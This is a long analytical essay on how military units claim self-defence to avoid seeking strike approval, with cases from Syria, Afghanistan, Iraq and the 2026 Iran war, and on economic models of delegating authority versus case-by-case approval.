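Corn traces the problem to the Cold War. The peacetime rules of 1981 were mainly meant to protect aircraft carriers and their escorts from a surprise attack by the Soviet navy. An attack on a warship is plausibly an attack on the whole country, so the drafters used ideas from the law on when a state may go to war in self-defence. Later versions applied the same ideas to platoons and individual soldiers. Corn thinks they fit badly there, because a hungry crowd that threatens a soldier at a food distribution point has not attacked the United States as a nation.

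The same definition of self-defence applied to everyone, so a broader official view of national self-defence after 2001 also gave a sergeant at a checkpoint more latitude. Because the rules call self-defence an "inherent right", many officers came to believe that no superior could limit it. Corn replies that soldiers on duty use force as agents of the state, which can limit the authority it gives them. He relies on the legal doctrine of public authority, which justifies an official's otherwise criminal act if the official had authority to protect the interest at stake, the conditions for using that authority existed, and the act was necessary and proportionate.

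Corn argues that the standing rules blur a soldier's authority to defend against an attack with the state's authority to attack its enemies. The law of armed conflict lets troops attack civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities, even if the danger is not imminent. But lawyers disagreed about which civilians this covered and for how long. Troops in Iraq and Afghanistan had little clear guidance, so they relied on claims of self-defence instead.

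Corn believes the law would have allowed the vast majority of these attacks anyway. He worries more that troops will carry the habit into less violent missions. For example, paratroopers who went to Haiti to help after the 2010 earthquake brought an overly aggressive idea of self-defence from Afghanistan.

Corn's most direct evidence that units avoided making requests is in a footnote. NATO's force in Afghanistan had separate rules, numbered 421 to 424, for attacking people who showed hostile intent but posed no imminent threat. A military lawyer told Corn that units frequently relied on a broad reading of hostile intent and imminence instead of asking higher headquarters for authority to use these rules. The lawyer is unnamed and gave no count, but a slow or strict request process would encourage exactly this substitution.

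Some units went further and drew insurgents into attacking so that they could shoot back, a practice known as baited self-defence. Corn considers it improper. A related question arose when Michael Behenna, an Army lieutenant, shot a detainee in the Iraqi desert during an unauthorised interrogation and said the man had lunged for his pistol. A military appeals court upheld Behenna's conviction because he had lost the right to self-defence by unlawfully threatening the man with the pistol. Baiting is a harder case because a patrol may lawfully go where it expects an ambush.

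Senior headquarters can also stretch the definition of self-defence. Under the Marines' rules in the second battle of Fallujah in 2004, no force had been declared hostile and Marines could use force only in self-defence. But they were to treat anyone openly carrying arms as showing hostile intent, unless there was evidence to the contrary. They could therefore attack a class of people on sight, much as if that class had been declared hostile.

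Corn proposes several changes:

- Soldiers could use deadly force in self-defence only as a last resort, against violence or an imminent threat of violence likely to cause death or serious injury.
- The rules would no longer treat every attempt to impede a mission as grounds for deadly force, or call self-defence an "inherent right and obligation".
- New supplemental measures would say when troops may attack civilians who take part in hostilities.
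- The rules on individual and small-unit self-defence would also become supplemental measures, which headquarters would adapt to each mission.

The new measures on civilians would do the most to stop relabelling, because they would give commanders an honest way to get the authority they need. Narrowing self-defence without adding these measures would give commanders even more reason to stretch the remaining definition. The last change is the riskiest, because if a staff officer left the self-defence measure out of an order, troops might not know whether they could shoot back. Corn accepts that people can reasonably disagree about that change.

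### The case for a broad reading

Soldiers who wait until a threat is immediate may wait too long. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. Investigators concluded that the existing rules had allowed the ship to defend itself before the first hit, but the United States still gave its ships wider authority afterwards. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. A definition of an immediate threat narrow enough to have prevented the Vincennes disaster could make losses like those on the Stark more likely.

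Gaston found similar trade-offs on land. European troops mostly worked under narrow definitions of self-defence from their own countries' criminal law, and many held back further because they feared prosecution. A British soldier said limits like these created a much higher risk of men "going home in bodybags". Separate rules on hostile intent could have allowed some of the force that these definitions ruled out, but they were often unavailable because of policy or tactical restrictions. A narrow reading can also endanger civilians. In the Central African Republic, according to a human rights investigator, armed gangs knew that French soldiers could do little to stop them, and sometimes taunted the soldiers by throwing pieces of their victims' flesh at them.

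Under the broad reading, international troops in Afghanistan killed civilians who came too close to convoys, ran away during night raids or dug irrigation ditches. In Helmand, a journalist saw US soldiers shoot a man who was carrying a yellow plastic container across a river. They shot him because insurgents used such containers for bombs, but he had no weapon or bomb parts. The soldiers then asked for permission to shoot whoever came to collect the body, and a superior refused. They had not asked before the first shooting because they treated it as self-defence, so no superior had the chance to refuse it.

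Gaston cites a US Army finding that the vast majority of civilian casualties in Afghanistan happened in self-defence situations. But most international soldiers who fired their weapons there were responding to an attack or an apparent threat, so most mistakes would happen in self-defence situations even if soldiers were no more careless in them than at other times.

Gaston wants an outer limit on what counts as imminent. For countries that keep self-defence narrow, Gaston also wants the rules on indirect threats to be harder to withdraw than other permissions to attack. Corn starts from a different legal argument but similarly concludes that troops need clear authority to act against indirect threats, so that they don't have to call everything self-defence.

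### Talon Anvil

The most detailed reports of a unit claiming self-defence to avoid seeking approval come from the air war against Islamic State. Dave Philipps of The New York Times described the unit, Talon Anvil, in the Fresh Air interview *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria*. It was a secret strike cell of about 20 people, mainly from the Army's Delta Force, who chose targets from drone video. Philipps estimates that they launched 80 or 90 percent of the strikes.

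Normally, the cell had to watch a target to check for civilians. Then a commander, sometimes sitting next to a lawyer, decided whether to strike. This could take minutes, or weeks for an important target. A self-defence strike skipped these steps. Philipps says the commander too often answered "no" or "wait", so the cell began to label most of its strikes self-defence.

Talon Anvil worked within Task Force 9, the special operations unit in charge of US ground operations in Syria. By late 2018, the task force claimed self-defence for about 80 percent of the air strikes it called in, according to The New York Times' *How the US hid an airstrike that killed dozens of civilians in Syria* (2021). Its own soldiers were usually well behind the front lines.

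The 80 percent figure alone is weak evidence of abuse. The rules also covered the defence of local allies, who were doing most of the ground fighting, so a task force that mainly helped allies in trouble could honestly report a high share. The location of the targets is stronger evidence. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that, according to officials, the cell improperly claimed self-defence on numerous missions, even when the targets were far from the fighting. In Philipps's account, the refusals and delays came first, which gave the cell a motive. That account comes largely from people who worked with the cell, and no public log shows how the share changed as approvals became harder to get.

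Some of those people objected at the time. Pilots refused to drop bombs, and intelligence analysts argued with the cell over secure phones. CIA officers complained to the Defense Department's inspector general, alleging that in about ten incidents the task force had attacked knowing that civilians would die. The inspector general's report is secret, but a former task force officer told the Times that the inspector general found all of those strikes legal.

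If these sources are right, some of the strikes were deliberate evasion. Many others probably came from stretching the definition of hostile intent, under which even a car driving miles from friendly forces could sometimes be a target. Inexperience also played a part. Members of the cell rotated out after about three months, and people who worked with it noticed that bad strikes sometimes clustered when a new team arrived.

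Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties for the Pentagon, found that the casualty rate in Syria rose every year the cell operated there, reaching about ten times the rate of similar operations in Afghanistan. One would expect this if the cell was skipping safeguards, but the published figure doesn't separate self-defence strikes from others. Some people defended the cell to Philipps by saying that a more cautious campaign might have taken eight years instead of four, leaving more people under Islamic State for longer. This is a serious argument for approving more strikes, but it doesn't justify mislabelling them as self-defence.

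### Baghuz, March 2019

The best-known strike came at the end of the war, when Islamic State's last fighters and thousands of their relatives were trapped in a camp at Baghuz. *Centcom's Full Statement on Baghuz Strike* (2021), published by Just Security with critical notes, gives US Central Command's account. Early on 18 March, the fighters attacked the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), the main US partner on the ground, and caused more than 30 casualties. After 10 am, SDF troops at a position in danger of being overrun asked for air strikes and reported that there were no civilians in the area. A US special forces officer checked standard-definition drone video, saw no civilians either, and ordered the strikes, which were logged as self-defence.

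A drone with a much better camera was also overhead, sending video to an operations centre in Qatar. Staff there did not know that the task force was about to strike, and Central Command says the task force did not know about the drone. According to the Times, the video showed two or three men with rifles, who did not seem to be fighting, and a crowd of women and children sheltering by the river. An initial assessment put the dead at about 70. Central Command later said that 80 people had died. It counted 16 as fighters and four as civilians, and could not say which the other 60 were.

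After the Times published its findings, the Secretary of Defense ordered a review by General Michael Garrett, whose team examined 124 documents and 29 hours of video. In the U.S. Army's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022), Garrett concluded that the officer had followed the rules of engagement, which the President had authorised for defensive strikes, and had not broken the law of war. The officer had repeatedly received confirmation that the area was clear, and through no fault of his own had relied on data that was "not fully accurate". Garrett found that the military had reported the deaths late, but he found no evidence of a cover-up.

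The Pentagon also changed its casualty figures. It now said the strike had killed 52 enemies, all but one of them adult men, and four civilians, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon investigation of 2019 Syrian strike concludes with no disciplinary action*. Inkstick's *The Failures of the Baghuz Strike Investigation* criticises the military for reportedly counting every adult man at the site as a fighter, whether or not he was armed.

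The public evidence fits honest error about the civilians better than evasion. Helping a partner who is about to be overrun is a central case of collective self-defence, and the officer had been told that the area was clear. The self-defence claim looks weaker if, as the Times reports, the armed men had left the fighting by the time the bombs fell. Evasion remains possible because an Air Force lawyer, Dean Korsak, reported concerns that the unit was adding details to the strike log to justify a self-defence claim. Garrett rejected the allegations of concealment, but the military published only a two-page summary of his review, and that summary does not mention the log.

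The Baghuz strike is also weak evidence about Talon Anvil, because the officer who ordered it came from the 5th Special Forces Group, while the cell was mainly Delta Force. Garrett examined only one day's strikes, so his conclusions don't refute the reports about the task force's general use of self-defence.

### Kunduz, October 2015

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US combat role had officially ended the year before, and under the public rules American advisers in NATO's training mission could generally attack the Taliban only in self-defence. Daily Sabah's *US troops confused over Afghan mission* (2016) reports that as the Afghan army struggled, US aircraft also began to defend partnered Afghan units, and the limits of self-defence became less clear.

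US special forces could also act under a separate counter-terrorism authority. In the four days before the attack, they called in nine air strikes under that authority and 13 under the training mission, according to the Lincoln Daily News. Soldiers told investigators that the rules were too complicated and asked for clearer guidance.

That night, Afghan troops planned to clear a former intelligence headquarters that they believed insurgents had occupied. The US ground commander agreed to have air support ready. He was at a police compound, from which he could see neither the headquarters nor the hospital. The Afghans described the target to him by phone and through an interpreter, according to *Answers to MSF's Questions in Response to the U.S. Military Investigation* (2020), an insider's account. The gunship had moved off course to avoid hostile fire. This affected its targeting system,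 and the crew ended up looking at the hospital instead.

*Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (2016) recounts that the crew saw nine unarmed people walking about, had doubts, and asked the ground team for confirmation several times. The ground team replied that the Taliban controlled the compound and that the people were hostile, and cleared the crew to fire. The crew's questions could have substituted for a superior's review, but the ground team could not see the building and was already convinced that it was the right one.

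The ground commander justified the U.S. strike on the hospital as self-defence. Investigators called it "a disproportional response to a threat that did not exist", according to PBS's *Punishments but no criminal charges in U.S. attack on hospital*. They also concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. According to a summary by the American Society of International Law, the investigators held that the troops should have presumed the hospital was civilian because nobody had identified it as a lawful target.

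General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, blamed the Afghan hospital strike on human error, equipment failures and poor communication (Garamone, 2016, *Centcom Commander*). He said that the failures did not amount to a war crime and that the term was typically reserved for intentional acts. The military disciplined 16 people but court-martialled none (Eckel, 2016, *Pentagon says Afghan hospital strike not a war crime; 16 soldiers disciplined*).

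The mistake about the building was honest, though several people were careless. The claim of self-defence looks like a separate failure of interpretation. The commander could not see the intended target either, so he had little basis for deciding that anyone there was about to attack. Air support for troops clearing a building is also close to the line between defending a partner and attacking for the mission. The published findings don't show that he claimed self-defence to avoid asking a superior. His rules of engagement made self-defence the main authority for using force against the Taliban, which gave him a reason to see the fight as self-defence.

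### Signs a supervisor could watch for

When approvals tighten, the share of actions that a unit reports as self-defence can rise even if nobody relabels anything, so a rise is an obvious sign of relabelling but not proof of it. Suppose a unit carries out 150 approved strikes and 50 self-defence strikes a month, which makes the self-defence share 25 percent. If headquarters tightens the rules and approved strikes fall to 50, the share doubles to 50 percent even though the unit defends itself exactly as often as before.

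The number of self-defence strikes is more informative. If it rises from 50 to 150 while approved strikes fall from 150 to 50, the total is still 200, and self-defence strikes seem to have replaced the ones headquarters stopped approving. This isn't proof, because the enemy may have started an offensive, or the government may have authorised the defence of a new partner. The unit may also have been asking for permission it didn't need, and stopped once asking became slow. A supervisor can check these explanations against things the unit doesn't control, such as partner casualties and the number of self-defence strikes by neighbouring units.

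Individual cases can be stronger evidence than totals. If a superior refuses a strike on a building and the unit hits it in self-defence two hours later, the unit should explain in its report what changed, such as someone inside opening fire. A supervisor can also ask how long the unit watched the target and how far the target was from the people under threat. Self-defence can still be justified after two hours of watching, because a threat can appear suddenly, but if nothing changed in that time, the unit could probably have asked for authority to strike.

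People in a fight write short logs and may add details later in good faith, so the supervisor needs both the original entry and the additions, with the time of each. The same would apply to a software agent with emergency powers.

Objections from outside the unit are useful because outsiders may have seen the same events without sharing the unit's wish to act. In Syria, pilots, analysts and the CIA objected, which is harder to dismiss than a complaint from one rival. But the task force that ordered the Baghuz strike also made the first assessment of it. A supervisor who relies on such assessments will learn mostly about the mistakes a unit is willing to admit. It would be better for someone outside the unit to review a random sample of self-defence claims, including those nobody has complained about.

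If a supervisor responds to misuse by requiring approval for self-defence as well, troops under fire will have to wait. Other safeguards don't involve permission. After the Baghuz strike, the military began to require high-definition video for similar strikes and made strike cells coordinate with any coalition surveillance aircraft in the area. Just Security points out that this amounts to admitting that such precautions were feasible even for self-defence strikes.

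## Choosing between case-by-case approval and delegation in advance

A superior who keeps getting the same kind of request can continue to decide each one or give subordinates authority over all such cases in advance. Advance delegation ends the wait for approval and removes much of the temptation to pass an attack off as self-defence. But the superior loses the chance to stop a bad decision before anyone carries it out.

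### A simple test

Suppose a headquarters has to decide whether its units should ask before striking vehicles on a certain road. Six quantities matter:

- *p* is the chance that the superior would rightly forbid a given strike.
- *c* is the chance that a review catches such a strike.
- *L* is the loss if the unit carries it out.
- *q* is the chance that waiting for an answer loses the opportunity.
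- *V* is the value of the opportunity.
- *A* is the cost of the attention that a request takes up.

Asking prevents an expected loss of *p* · *c* · *L*. It costs *A* every time, and it costs *V* whenever a good strike disappears during the wait. Units should therefore ask when

*p* · *c* · *L* > *q* · (1 − *p*) · *V* + *A*

Say the superior would forbid 2 percent of the strikes. A bad strike does 1,000 units of harm, a good one is worth 20, and each request costs 2 in attention. The answer then depends on how good the review is and how long the targets last:

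| Chance review catches a bad strike (*c*) | Chance waiting loses the target (*q*) | Benefit of asking | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 16 | 7.9 | Ask |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 16 | 19.6 | Delegate |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 6 | 7.9 | Delegate |

If review catches 80 percent of bad strikes, delegation becomes the better choice once the chance of losing the target passes about 71 percent. If that chance stays at 30 percent, delegation is better when review catches fewer than about 39 percent of bad strikes. A headquarters could easily fall below that rate without noticing, since it would still be reading and signing every request.

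The numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to agree on because putting civilian deaths and escaped enemies on the same scale is a moral and political judgment. If the harm of a bad strike were 500 instead of 1,000, the first case would be almost a tie, at 8 against 7.9.

Dividing a class before choosing often helps. Suppose half of those strikes are in open desert, where 0.1 percent are bad, and half are near houses, where 3.9 percent are. The average is still 2 percent. With the values in the first case, asking about a desert strike brings a benefit of 0.8 and a loss of 8.0, while asking about a strike near houses brings a benefit of 31.2 and a loss of 7.8. The headquarters should delegate the desert strikes and keep case-by-case approval for those near houses. Compared with delegating every strike, this gains an average of 11.7 per strike, while asking about every strike gains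 8.1.

### What the test leaves out

The test assumes that a superior never refuses a good request. If the superior wrongly refuses a share *w* of the good requests that could still be acted on after the wait, the expected loss from asking rises by *w* · (1 − *q*) · (1 − *p*) · *V*. In the first case, *w* would have to reach about 59 percent to change the answer, because missing a good strike does so much less harm than carrying out a bad one. But when the purpose of the strike is to rescue troops, as at Ganjgal, *V* may be as large as *L*, and even a few wrongful refusals can do terrible harm.

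It also leaves out a benefit of delay. If a vehicle drives off during the wait, the unit can't hit it by mistake either. With this included, the benefit of asking is *p* · *L* · (*c* + *q* − *c* · *q*). That comes to 19.6 in the second case, which is practically a tie, and 10.2 in the third, so asking is worthwhile there after all. This correction only works for targets that move. Delay alone doesn't protect a school that a target list wrongly shows as a barracks.

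The six quantities also affect each other. A superior can study five requests a day but will skim two hundred, so *c* falls as requests increase. People who approve the actions of software agents have the same problem. Delegating the easy cases can therefore improve the review of the hard ones. *p* may also change once nobody is checking, because some commanders become more careful when they alone will answer for a mistake and others take more chances.

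### Formal and real authority

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) helps explain why a review might catch so little. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who knows too little to judge a proposal will usually approve it, for fear of choosing something worse, so the subordinate has real authority even though the superior has the right to decide.

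In their model, the superior and the subordinate each work to find out which of several projects is best. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. The subordinate's favourite project gives the superior only a fraction α of the best possible payoff, and the superior's favourite gives the subordinate only a fraction β of theirs. Leaving aside the cost of the superior's own effort, the superior can expect these shares of the best payoff:

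- *E* + (1 − *E*) · *e* · α when the superior keeps formal authority, since the superior approves the subordinate's proposal only when uninformed.
- *e* · α + (1 − *e*) · *E* when the superior delegates, since the subordinate takes the superior's suggestion only when uninformed.

Delegation reduces the superior's control, but it also gives the subordinate more reason to study the options. A subordinate whom the superior will probably overrule gains little from studying them. The return on the subordinate's extra effort is proportional to 1 − *E* when the superior keeps authority and to 1 − β · *E* when the superior delegates. The second return is larger whenever the superior and subordinate disagree.

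For example, suppose *E* is 0.5, α is 0.8, β is 0.6, and *e* equals the return on the subordinate's effort. Then *e* is 0.5 without delegation and 0.7 with it. The superior gets 70 percent of the best payoff by keeping authority and 71 percent by delegating. If the superior is instead informed 80 percent of the time, keeping authority gives 83 percent and delegating gives 80 percent. This fits Aghion and Tirole's prediction that organisations will keep the decisions their leaders understand well and delegate the unfamiliar ones.

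Aghion and Tirole's results on urgency and overload are directly relevant to strike approvals. The less time a superior has before a proposal loses its value, the more likely the superior is to approve it after a cursory look. A superior with too many subordinates also has less time to study each proposal, and ends up approving some bad ones. But Aghion and Tirole also find that some overload can be good for a firm, because subordinates show more initiative when they believe the boss is too busy to interfere.

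The allocation of authority also affects what the superior learns. A subordinate whose aims differ a lot from the superior's may withhold information that would help the superior overrule a proposal, but if their aims are close, keeping authority at the top can encourage the subordinate to share more. A headquarters that wants candid requests therefore has a reason not to punish units for what they reveal in them.

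Aghion and Tirole describe contingent delegation, an arrangement between approval and full delegation. The subordinate starts without permission, and the superior can stop the project later. Stopping it does some harm, so the superior intervenes only when letting it continue would do more. This would suit a patrol or a blockade, which a commander can call back, but not an air strike.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top and delegation is only informal. Military delegation is much like this, since a superior can withdraw an authority at any time, but withdrawing it can't undo strikes already carried out.

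Initiative matters less when everyone already knows which acts are wrong. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with models of embezzlement or tax evasion, where closer checking makes people behave better. The use of force has elements of both kinds of model, because every pilot knows not to bomb a hospital, but it takes effort to find out whether a particular building is one. They also assume in their basic model that each side's favourite project does the other at least some good. They accept that full delegation is a poor choice if the subordinate might impose something very harmful, which is the main worry with weapons.

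### Advice from a biased subordinate

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that delegating a decision to a better-informed subordinate is often better than keeping it and following the subordinate's advice, because a subordinate whose aims differ from the superior's will slant the advice. The superior should delegate unless their aims conflict strongly compared with the superior's own uncertainty.

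A standard example shows why. Suppose the right choice is a number between 0 and 1, such as how far forward to place a line of outposts, and every number is equally likely. The subordinate knows the right number but always wants to go 0.1 further. The superior's loss is the square of the distance between the actual choice and the right one. If the superior delegates, the subordinate always chooses a number 0.1 too high, so the loss is 0.1², or 0.01.

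If the superior keeps the decision, the subordinate can't credibly report an exact number, since the superior would expect it to be exaggerated. The most precise advice the superior can trust has only two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The superior then chooses the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. This gives the subordinate no reason to lie. If the right number is exactly 0.3, the subordinate wants 0.4, which is equally far from both choices. If the right number is lower, the subordinate prefers 0.15, and if it is higher, 0.65. Because the advice is so crude, the expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³) / 12, or about 0.031, which is about three times the loss under delegation.

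Without advice, the superior would choose 0.5 and expect to lose about 0.083. In this example, delegation is better than keeping control until the bias reaches about 0.29.

Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the superior worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This seems to count against military approvals, which resemble a veto because a refusal leaves the unit with its existing rules.

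One reason not to take that example too far is that it depends on a sliding scale, while most requests for wider authority need a yes or a no. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) finds that when an uninformed superior has to accept or reject a project, advice from a subordinate with a small bias works exactly as well as delegation, because the superior can follow whatever the subordinate recommends. This has no drawback in the model, but a headquarters that always says yes has in practice delegated the decision while still making its units wait.

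Advice can also break down completely. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) explains that a superior who expects uninformed recommendations will ignore them, and a subordinate who expects to be ignored has no reason to become informed. Neither can fix this alone. Delegation avoids the problem because the subordinate's information directly affects the outcome.

In the outpost example, the superior also can't check the advice or punish a lie, and knows nothing that the subordinate doesn't. In practice, a commander who requests a strike can attach video and may face a court martial for faking it, and senior officials may know about a ceasefire negotiation that the unit has never heard of. The subordinate in the example is also only ever off by 0.1, but a strike on the wrong building can do a thousand times more harm than a good strike does good, so even a very reliable subordinate may need a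 check.

### Iraq, 2016 and 2017

The war against Islamic State is a partial test of delegation, because the US-led coalition moved strike approval down to one-star generals and then to colonels while the fighting continued. In December 2016 its commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, also let some coalition advisers near the front in Iraq call in strikes without going through the strike cell in Baghdad.

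The change plausibly saved time, since requests had fewer levels to pass through. Iraqi troops had taken heavy losses in eastern Mosul, so faster support was valuable. But the public case for the change rests mostly on officers' statements. Approval times from before and after the change would make it much stronger.

Critics pointed to civilian deaths. Airwars, a group that monitors air strikes, recorded far more civilian deaths from coalition strikes in 2017 than in 2016. American commanders replied that they had moved decisions closer to the fighting without relaxing the rules protecting civilians.

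Both could be right, because the fighting changed at the same time. In early 2017 Iraqi forces entered western Mosul, where streets were narrow, families were trapped in their homes, and Islamic State fighters stopped many people from leaving. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes in farmland, and 1 percent hit a house with two civilians inside, killing 20 civilians in total. If it then carries out 2,000 strikes in a city, with the same error rate but six civilians in each house, 120 die. Deaths rise sixfold even though the people approving strikes are no more careless than before.

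The rise in deaths therefore can't show how much harm delegation did, if any. A fairer comparison would use strikes in the same neighbourhood in the same weeks, some approved by colonels and some by generals. Even that would be imperfect, since generals would probably have kept the riskiest cases for themselves.

The worst known strike of the battle suggests that returning approvals to generals might not have helped much. On 17 March 2017 an American aircraft bombed a building in western Mosul to kill two snipers on the roof. The building collapsed and killed more than 100 civilians sheltering inside. US investigators attributed the collapse to explosives that Islamic State had stored there, which some residents disputed. The investigators also concluded that neither the coalition nor the Iraqi troops who asked for the strike had known about the civilians. A general with the same information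 would probably have approved it too, although one with more time might have insisted on finding out who was inside.

In 2021 the Pentagon began reviews of the 2019 Baghuz strike and of the battle for Raqqa, another city that Islamic State had held. Both reviews found that the department had no codified policies for preventing or responding to civilian harm, according to *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes* (Myers, 2023). The coalition had therefore handed approvals to more junior officers without a settled department-wide policy to guide them. The Pentagon issued a 52-page instruction on civilian harm in December 2023.

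### Strikes outside war zones, 2013 to 2025

The United States has also changed several times who approves strikes in countries where it isn't openly at war, such as Yemen and Somalia. Each new administration has tended to undo the previous one's policy.

| Year | Who changed the rules | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | President Obama | Officials from several agencies review proposed strikes. The target must pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and there must be near certainty that no civilians will be harmed. |
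| 2017 | President Trump | Commanders decide individual strikes within plans approved for each country. The target no longer has to pose an imminent threat. |
| 2021 | President Biden | Commanders need White House permission again while officials review the policy. |
| 2022 | President Biden | The President generally approves the people whom US forces may target. |
| 2025 | Defence Secretary Hegseth | Commanders can authorise more strikes and raids themselves, against a wider range of people. |

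The case for central control is fairly good here. A strike in a country that hasn't agreed to a war can cause a diplomatic crisis, and officials in Washington usually know more about that risk than the commander does. Many of the targets are people whom intelligence agencies have followed for months, so another day of review may lose little. But even after those months, a suspect may appear in the open for only ten minutes. Committees of senior officials also have limited time, and reviewing a strike against a minor commander in Somalia may not be a good use of it.

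The 2017 rules delegated authority in advance, with conditions. The President approved a plan for a country, and commanders decided individual cases within it. US strikes in Somalia became much more frequent over the next few years. The increase could mean that approvals had been holding strikes back, but the war there was also changing, and the new rules allowed strikes on people whom the old ones had protected.

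The 2017 rules and the 2025 directive each changed both who approves strikes and who can be targeted. If civilian deaths rise after such a change, the cause could be weaker review, a longer list of targets, or more strikes with the same error rate. To learn whether delegation is safe, a government would have to change the approval level while keeping the target list the same. The interim step in 2021 came closest to this because it mainly changed who approved strikes, but it was temporary and moved approval up rather than down.

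Commanders in Somalia could often carry out strikes in defence of partner forces under separate rules, so tightening the main policy didn't put every strike under White House control.

### The 2026 Iran campaign and "stupid rules of engagement"

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Two days later, Hegseth repeated his line about "stupid rules of engagement" and promised "no politically correct wars".

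*Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* acknowledges that Hegseth may have meant that rules shouldn't be so restrictive or so full of legal detail that troops can't act. Overly cautious rules can endanger a force and make it miss opportunities, and troops often complain about rules that are complicated or keep changing. The account of the helicopter at Ganjgal makes the appeal of his view easy to see. But overly permissive rules with poor supervision can lead to civilian deaths, and the long-term harm from those deaths may outweigh the tactical benefit. The article suggests judging new rules by whether they are clear and work well, and says Hegseth's phrase makes limits themselves sound like the problem.

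The remark is poor evidence of what the rules for Iran were, because Hegseth named no rule that he had removed. A secretary can talk loosely in public and still approve careful rules in private, or the reverse. Critics can reasonably worry that officers who hear such language will feel pressure to approve strikes quickly, just as Amore thought McChrystal's directive pushed officers towards refusing them. In both cases, it is hard to show that a leader's tone changed a particular decision.

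Other safeguards seem to have weakened around the same time. An internal Pentagon review reportedly listed staffing cuts among the causes of a mistaken strike on the war's first day. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that several Western countries met at NATO headquarters in September 2026 to discuss protecting civilians in war, and that the United States sent no delegation although it had co-founded the effort. A superior who delegates more needs good training, reliable data and honest reviews afterwards to catch the mistakes that case-by-case approval no longer will.

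### The Minab school strike

The mistaken strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026). *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reports at least 165 civilian deaths, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died.

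There is strong evidence that the United States was responsible. Bowman and colleagues reported in March that a preliminary American assessment had found the US at fault and that the military had opened a formal investigation. The New York Times (2026) reached the same conclusion from satellite images, social media posts and verified videos, which showed a precision strike on the school at about the same time as attacks on a neighbouring naval base. The school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Just Security describes those buildings as a lawful target. The Americans probably meant to hit the base and wrongly thought the school was part of it.

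The evidence about why they thought so is weaker because it comes mainly from anonymous officials, but the accounts largely agree. The Washington Post (2026) interviewed more than a dozen people and reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. Other reports said the intelligence was out of date. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

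In July, CNN's sources said that the military's targeting databases contained warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. They said senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to have targets ready for the start of the war (Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* describes this earlier report). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says there were repeated alerts to check the intelligence again.

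If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders approved the Minab strike and missed the mistake, so this isn't a case of a junior officer misusing delegated authority. In the test's terms, *c* was very low for this target because the commanders had set aside the one warning that could have helped them. Requiring approval from someone even more senior would have helped little unless that person had insisted on a fresh look at the site.

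Checking any one building again would probably have risked little, because a naval base can't move, so *q* should be close to zero. With the earlier values for *p*, *L* and *A*, a check on a target like that is worthwhile if it catches more than 10 percent of the errors. A reasonable counterargument is that commanders planning the first day of a war want to hit many targets before the enemy can move people and weapons out of them, and checking every site again could delay the whole attack. But they could have checked the sites with the oldest intelligence first, or left doubtful ones for the second day.

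The role of artificial intelligence is less clear. In March, officials told The New York Times that the cause was unlikely to be new technology and more likely to be ordinary human error. The newspaper reported that the military used Claude, Anthropic's language model, alongside its Maven Smart System to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but that Claude did not directly create targets. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had listed overreliance on AI as one contributing factor, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts (cited in Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*).

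That headline goes too far, since AI was one item on a list of four. Erfan is also openly hostile to the administration and was summarising another outlet's account of an unreleased review. Both accounts could be true, because the original mistake may have been an old human error in a database, and people may have trusted software to process thousands of targets without looking for such errors. Software might also help prevent them. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with public maps could flag suspicious sites for a person to check. That would raise *c* without making every strike wait for another officer.

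Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that a person's approval may not ensure control when AI speeds up targeting and leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The warning closely resembles Aghion and Tirole's result on urgency. Commanders with two thousand proposed targets and one night to approve them will have formal authority over every target but real authority over very few.

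Critics have a strong case about the precautions. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, as the law of armed conflict requires. CNN's later report of ignored warnings supports this, if accurate. Their case against Hegseth's rules of engagement is weaker. He made his remark two days after the strike, so the remark can't have influenced the strike, though he had used similar language the year before. Nothing in the public reports shows that a change to the rules, or the wider authorities of 2025, led anyone to put the school on the target list.

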